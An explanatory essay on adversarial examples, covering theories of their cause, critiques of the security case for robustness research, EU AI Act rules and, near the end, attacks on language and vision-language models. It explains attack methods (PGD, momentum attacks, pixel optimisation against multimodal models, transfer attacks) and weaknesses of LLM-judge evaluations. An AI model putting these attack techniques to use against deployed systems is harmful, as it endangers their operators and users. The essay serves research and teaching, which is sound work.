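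Under the theorem, a classifier can be robust only if it makes almost no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that achieves this on the two spheres after training on a modest amount of data. The method uses the distances between points, which are larger on the outer sphere. Robust classification of the spheres is therefore possible, though it is very hard to train standard networks to do it.

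It is unclear how much of this applies to photographs, which do not lie evenly on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues themselves found that MNIST classifiers could become more robust without making fewer ordinary errors. Ilyas and colleagues argue that geometry cannot be the whole explanation because adversarial training produces fairly robust networks on standard datasets. Geometry also does not explain why a network can learn to recognise deer by training on perturbed cats labelled as deer.

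### Too little data

Schmidt and colleagues proposed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust classification needs many more examples than ordinary classification. In their theoretical model, as summarised by Ilyas and colleagues, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number proportional to √d, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. The extra examples help because a classifier learned from one noisy example has that example's noise in its weights, and averaging over more examples reduces it. The noise mostly cancels out on a new image, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that lines up with it.

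Consistent with this account, generated training images have produced much of the progress in robust accuracy since 2017, and the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues gained 17 points from them. But a second network would not learn anything about real images from perturbations that exploited only noise in the first network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues see the two accounts as compatible. If robust training discards the non-robust features, each image contains less usable information, so the network needs more images.

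### Features that share directions

Since 2025 several researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. They start from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It stores each feature as a direction in a layer's activations, and because there are too many for all of them to be perpendicular, they overlap. When the network reads off how active feature j is, it gets

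aⱼ + the sum, over all other features i, of aᵢ × (overlap of i with j),

where the a's are the true activations. On ordinary images few features are active at once, so the extra terms stay small. An attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each rise by 0.1 and each overlaps with feature j by 0.1, the network reads a value of 1 for a feature that is absent. This is much like the aligned sum in the linear explanation, with internal features in place of pixels.

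Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making each feature rarer increases superposition, and the networks generally became more vulnerable as it increased. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, ResNet-18, they could not control superposition or measure it directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

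They suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. The toy results support a causal role in toy models, but the ResNet-18 result shows only that adversarial training changes the activations, so less superposition could be a by-product of robustness.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, claim more cautiously that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In a synthetic task, they calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between class directions, and PGD found nearly the same one, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attacks failed. Transfer between networks depended on how similarly the networks arranged their directions.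 The transfer rate was 5% when the data left the arrangement open and 98% when correlations in the data fixed it.

They then inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, and checked how well the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. When the layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With 10 dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the more accurate network, so something other than the overlap of its class directions must explain most of the attacks' structure. Overlaps in earlier layers might explain it, but the main experiments did not measure those.

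The superposition and features accounts can both be right, since one concerns the network and the other the data, but they differ on what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, fragility depends on the data and the attacker's budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how each represents it. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join the two accounts in a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint ones, which left fewer features to overlap. The set-up nearly guarantees this result, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the faint ones, so dropping the faint ones hardly affected the reconstruction.

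### Do robust models see more as people do?

If adversarial training makes a network ignore patterns that people cannot see, its judgements should become more like theirs. Consistent with this, the input gradient of an ordinary network looks like noise, while that of a robust network tends to highlight parts of the image that matter to people. Ilyas and colleagues derived a similar effect for two classes with bell-curve distributions, where robust training can bring the gradient closer to the direction from one class average to the other. Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks also sometimes change what people see in the image.

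People may also be able to see some of what ordinary networks respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which participants guessed which label a computer had given to adversarial images. They did much better than chance for most of the images. But they were predicting the computer's label, and might not have chosen it themselves.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They first reviewed evidence that robust networks are closer to biological vision than ordinary ones. For instance, images designed to change a robust network's response also affect people's judgements and activity in monkeys' visual cortex. In earlier experiments with small images, when a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed, people mostly agreed with the robust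 one.

Reznik and colleagues took four robust ImageNet classifiers, trained with PGD, and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures. For each picture, two of the four classifiers gave different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements per picture. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8% of the time.

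The figures near 50% are partly a result of the test's design. The two classifiers gave opposite answers on every picture, so a person who agreed with one disagreed with the other, and the average had to be 50%. The figures do show that none of the four classifiers was consistently closer to people than the others. The results for 17 other robust classifiers on the same pictures are a better test, because Reznik and colleagues had not used them to make the images. These classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. That gap is clear, but the pictures were chosen because robust classifiers disagree about them, and the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. All 21 classifiers were robust, so these comparisons cannot show whether adversarial training had brought them closer to human judgement than ordinary training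 would have.

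## Why the attacks led to robustness research, and the objections

Carlini and eight colleagues, including Goodfellow, Kurakin, Mądry, Papernot and Athalye, had designed many of the field's attacks and defences. In 2019 they gave three common reasons for studying robustness: to protect deployed systems from attackers, to find out how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machine learning still is from human abilities. These reasons rest on different premises, so an objection to one often does not apply to the others.

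### Attackers, worst cases and people

The security argument is that people will attack a deployed system whenever they gain from its mistakes. Carlini and colleagues mention malware authors who want a malicious file to pass as harmless, and advertisers who want to get past an ad-blocker. They also list the altered road sign, but note in a footnote that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. The argument depends on a real attacker who profits from the error and for whom a small perturbation is a sensible way to cause it.

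Worst-case testing is useful even when no attacker is expected, because it can find failures that random testing misses. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a search that follows the gradient may find it quickly. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a determined attacker cannot make the system fail, bad luck is unlikely to do so either. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose behaviour in the worst situation matters even if nobody would try to make it crash. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) calls resistance to attack a "simpler proxy objective" for the ultimate goal of models that rarely fail badly in high-stakes uses.

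The reasoning covers only accidental changes no larger than those the attacker is allowed. A network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel could still fail in fog, which changes many pixels by far more.

The comparison with people goes back to the FGSM paper of 2014, in which Goodfellow and colleagues argued that labelling a test set correctly does not show that a model understands its task. Carlini and colleagues used the comparison as a measure of progress. Machines match or beat people in accuracy on some tasks, but an attacker can often reduce them to random guessing, far worse than even the least informed person would do. This assumes that the attacks would not fool people, and the researchers note that people do seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they have very little time to look. The experiments on non-robust features also complicate the conclusion,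 because a network that recognises deer by patterns nobody can see has still learned something true about deer photographs, although not what a person would have learned.

### A shared library and a competition

Researchers could compare their results only if they ran the same attacks. If two teams each write their own attack and one reports a higher robust accuracy, its network may be more robust or its attack may be weaker. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes free software written to give researchers a shared set of attacks. Version 2.1.0 contained eleven attacks, from L-BFGS to PGD. Any bug fix that changed a benchmark figure required a new major version number, so that nobody would compare figures from before and after the fix.

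Papernot and colleagues were too optimistic when they wrote that high accuracy measured with CleverHans would correspond to a robust model, because a correctly implemented attack can still be the wrong one for the defence. Their example of how to report a result gives an accuracy of 97.9% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, but Mądry and colleagues had already shown that a network could score over 90% under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

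The machine-learning conference NIPS held competitions for targeted and untargeted attacks in 2017. The momentum iterative method won both. It modifies the basic iterative method by keeping a running total v of the gradients, each rescaled to the same size:

v⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = μ · v⁽ᵏ⁾ + g⁽ᵏ⁾, and x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(v⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾)).

The constant μ sets how slowly old gradients fade. If a pixel's rescaled derivative is 1.0 at the first step and −0.4 at the second, the basic iterative method moves the pixel up and then down. With μ = 1, the total after two steps is 0.6, which is still positive, so the pixel moves up both times. The winners attacked several models at once, as Liu and colleagues had done to make their images transfer to other models.

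The literature grew quickly, and there is no sign that interest has faded. A reading list by Carlini (2018), last updated in November 2019, links to a collection of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, that collection had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025. A group at Waseda trained a classifier on those entries to continue the list automatically, and by 1 September 2026 it had added 2,806 papers, about eight a day. The classifier accepts any paper it scores at 40% or more, so some of these probably do not belong.

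### What the EU AI Act requires

Adversarial examples also appear in official documents, including NIST's 2025 classification of attacks, which Talluri treats as the authoritative one, and the European Union's AI Act, which mentions them by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk systems must take measures, "where appropriate", against several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

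This definition does not specify a norm or a budget, or require the change to be small, so a disguise that fools a face recogniser would count. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without saying what that level is, and it tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A company could not tell from the text whether a robust accuracy of 75% at 8/255 would be enough.

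According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance both to attacks and to natural changes in the data. The Act, by contrast, discusses errors and faults under robustness but puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force a week before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation gives delays in preparing technical standards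 as one reason for the postponement. Most systems on the market before these dates will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

### The knocked-over stop sign

The best-known criticism of the security argument came from researchers in the field. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers would have to obey the rules that defence papers assume. They sorted attackers by what they are allowed to do and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

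| What the attacker may do | Realistic example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input so slightly that nobody can tell | none found |
| Change a given input in any way that preserves its content | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Produce any input that does not look suspicious | a banned person in disguise passing cameras and guards |
| Produce any input that carries a certain payload | spam, malware |
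| Produce any input at all | unlocking a stolen phone protected by face recognition |

Well over fifty recent defence papers assumed, roughly, that the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may only make changes with a small norm. Some real attackers have more freedom. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture because viewers will accept it, and a spammer can write the whole message from scratch.

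Gilmer and colleagues then went through the examples that defence papers used to justify their rules. An adversarial stop sign takes expertise to make and may fail on an unknown car. Knocking the sign over takes no expertise and works reliably in any light and from any angle. The wind knocks signs over too, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Similarly, an impostor at a guarded door would prefer a good prosthetic mask, which fools both the guard and the face-recognition system, to printed glasses that fool only the system.

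They also proposed a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model misclassifies one. Defences that reduce accuracy on clean images make this attack easier. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network misclassified 4.8% of clean images after ordinary training and 12.7% after PGD training, so the attacker would need about 8 attempts on average instead of 21.

The MNIST network from the same work had survived many attempts to break it within its ℓ∞ budget. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the budget and changed only background pixels, by any amount. The digits stayed readable, but accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six queries and without knowledge of its weights. These results don't contradict Mądry and colleagues, who had never claimed that the network could resist such changes,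 but they show how little the claimed robustness covers.

Goodfellow was one of the paper's authors but recorded his disagreement with parts of it. A model's total number of errors matters less, in his view, than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. FGSM picks out a single point near each image, a vanishingly small part of the space, yet most undefended networks fail there. He suggested weighing clean against robust accuracy by how often an attacker is likely to be present. If a fraction q of the inputs are attacks, then

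expected accuracy = (1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy.

After ordinary training, the wide CIFAR-10 network classifies 95.2% of clean images and 3.5% of attacked images correctly. After PGD training, the figures are 87.3% and 45.8%. PGD training therefore gives higher overall accuracy once q, the share of inputs that are attacked, exceeds about 16%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for another defence, where the threshold is 7.1%. Such attack rates may be realistic for a filter that people constantly try to evade, but hardly for a car's camera. The calculation also assumes that attackers will stay within the perturbation budget, which Gilmer and colleagues dispute in the rest of their paper.

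A year later Carlini and colleagues argued that even a defence with no security purpose needs a stated threat model, because otherwise no experiment could contradict its claims. This is a good reason to have exact rules, though not to prefer these particular ones.

### What attackers do in practice

In the six years to February 2021, researchers wrote more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning, but almost 90% of organisations in a recent survey said they were not equipped to protect their models. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, took this as a sign that the research was not reaching its users. But these organisations may not have needed it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security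 staff have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority.

When they presented the paper in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of failures and harms involving AI, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a few of the rest and found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

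This evidence is suggestive, but it could miss successful attacks. The researchers looked at pages near the detector's decision boundary. An attacker with gradients could push a page well past that boundary, making the detector confidently wrong, and the sample would not have included that page. Successful evasions may also be missing from incident databases because nobody noticed them. Apruzzese and colleagues were more careful in their talk than in their title, concluding only that they could not yet prove that real attackers compute gradients.

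Their economic argument is stronger. An attacker chooses the method that works for the least money and effort, and defenders should prepare for the most likely attacks. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. Both relied on what they knew about phishing. But the winners were the last to submit and the third-place team was the first, so query counts leave out the time people spent. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

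A real attacker also faces more than one model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and a message has to get past all of them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it is one part of a larger system.

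Others have reached similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) objects that academics carried out some supposedly real-world attacks without malice, and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), written by people who attack products to find their weaknesses, reports that simple methods fool many vision models. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that in systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, the measurements of traffic depend on one another and have to stay valid, so an attacker cannot change each one as freely as a pixel.

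All of this weakens the security argument for studying small perturbations of images, at least so far. It does not affect the case for worst-case testing, which does not depend on whether attackers exist. Attacks may also become more practical, because AI agents that write them reduce the need for expertise, which has been a large obstacle for attackers.

### A toy problem that became a goal

Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm limit as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that whatever solved it would also solve harder problems. Instead, the best solutions trained directly on the measure, and their robustness did not seem to carry over to other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

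Later tests also show that a high rank for one norm and one budget is poor evidence of robustness in general. Talluri criticizes "single-norm tunnel vision" and cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues (2023) that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Some models did well on average, but accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the most effective attack against each model.

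Gilmer and colleagues suggested that researchers continue the work but present it as a contribution to machine learning rather than to security, and test defences on kinds of change left out of training. In a footnote, Goodfellow defended the study of small perturbations as basic research that might help security later. The experiment with mislabelled cats and deer is a good example. It needed a perturbation so small that the image still looked like a cat, and researchers learned something from it about how networks classify images, even if no attacker ever uses one.

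### Pixels and tokens

In the 2020s much of the field turned to language models, where an attacker cannot use gradients as directly. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The computation after that is as smooth as in an image classifier, so backpropagation gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every number in the embedding. An attacker can use these derivatives to adjust the embedding, but it is difficult to convert the adjusted numbers back to text.

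Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. The token "good" is at (0.8, 0.1) and its nearest neighbour, "nice", is at (1.3, −0.5). If the derivatives of the loss are 2 and −1, an FGSM step of 0.05 leads to (0.85, 0.05). No token has that embedding, and the closest one is still "good", so rounding to a real token cancels the step. In an image, by contrast, a pixel that moves from 0.60 to 0.65 is still a valid pixel, only slightly brighter.

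To change the text at all, the attacker has to jump to "nice", about eleven times as far as the step went. The gradient describes the loss near "good" and may be badly wrong at that distance. Trying every combination is also infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token passage has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions. Text also has no natural equivalent of a budget of 8/255, since replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

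Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that searching over text is very inefficient and often close to random search. Automated attacks on image models had found worse cases than people could, but the strongest attacks on language models often came from human experts. Automated attacks may be catching up now that AI agents can devise new white-box attacks on language models.

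Models that read images as well as text again have a continuous input. An attacker who has the weights can choose some output text, compute how the loss for that text changes with each pixel, and adjust the pixels in small steps to lower that loss, much as Carlini and Wagner did with speech recordings. What researchers learned about image classifiers then applies to these models too, including the shortage of reliable defences. Many such models are harder to attack because companies keep their weights secret, so the attacker has to rely on transfer, which means making the adversarial image on another model.

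### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In *Position*, Rando and three colleagues argue that work on the security of language models faces worse problems than work on images ever did. Two of the colleagues, Carlini and Tramèr, had spent years breaking defences of image classifiers.

A successful attack is harder to define for language models than for image models. An image attack succeeds if the perturbation stays within the norm limit and the model gives the wrong label. With a language model, the aim is usually to prevent harmful output, which nobody has formally defined. The norm limit made sense for images because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would not be an interesting attack. But a harmful answer is harmful whatever the question was, so there is no natural limit on the input. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the language model, which would be pointless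 with an image classifier because the attacker could train it to give wrong labels.

The methods that worked best on images depend on a formal aim and a bounded set of attacks, which language models lack. A certificate must specify a limit on the attacks it covers, and adversarial training needs an attack that reliably comes close to the worst case. Defenders of language models therefore train mainly against attacks they already know about, which was also the weakness of FGSM training.

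Evaluation is also less reliable. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and such judges make mistakes. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while missing every harmful answer that the judge misses. A defence could also score well by refusing every request. Companies update their models without announcing it, so an experiment may be impossible to repeat a month later.

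Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that the field may finally be studying real attackers, as its critics had demanded, and that the difficulty comes from the problem itself. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. The researchers accept that this may be true in general, but answer that it applies to typical attacks and that the worst case has barely improved. They propose that each paper state whether it aims at practical security or scientific understanding. A paper on security can show a serious danger without measuring it exactly. A paper on understanding should choose a narrow, well-defined problem, such as image attacks under a norm limit.

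Gilmer and colleagues had criticised image researchers for studying exact rules that no attacker follows, and Rando and colleagues criticise language-model researchers for giving up exact rules. The two criticisms are compatible, because an exact problem is useful for science even when it doesn't describe real attacks well. But Rando and colleagues are too pessimistic about what exact rules achieved. Robustness to small perturbations is largely unsolved, as they say, yet a fixed perturbation budget and a standard set of attacks made it possible to measure the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% in 2017 to almost 74% in 2024.
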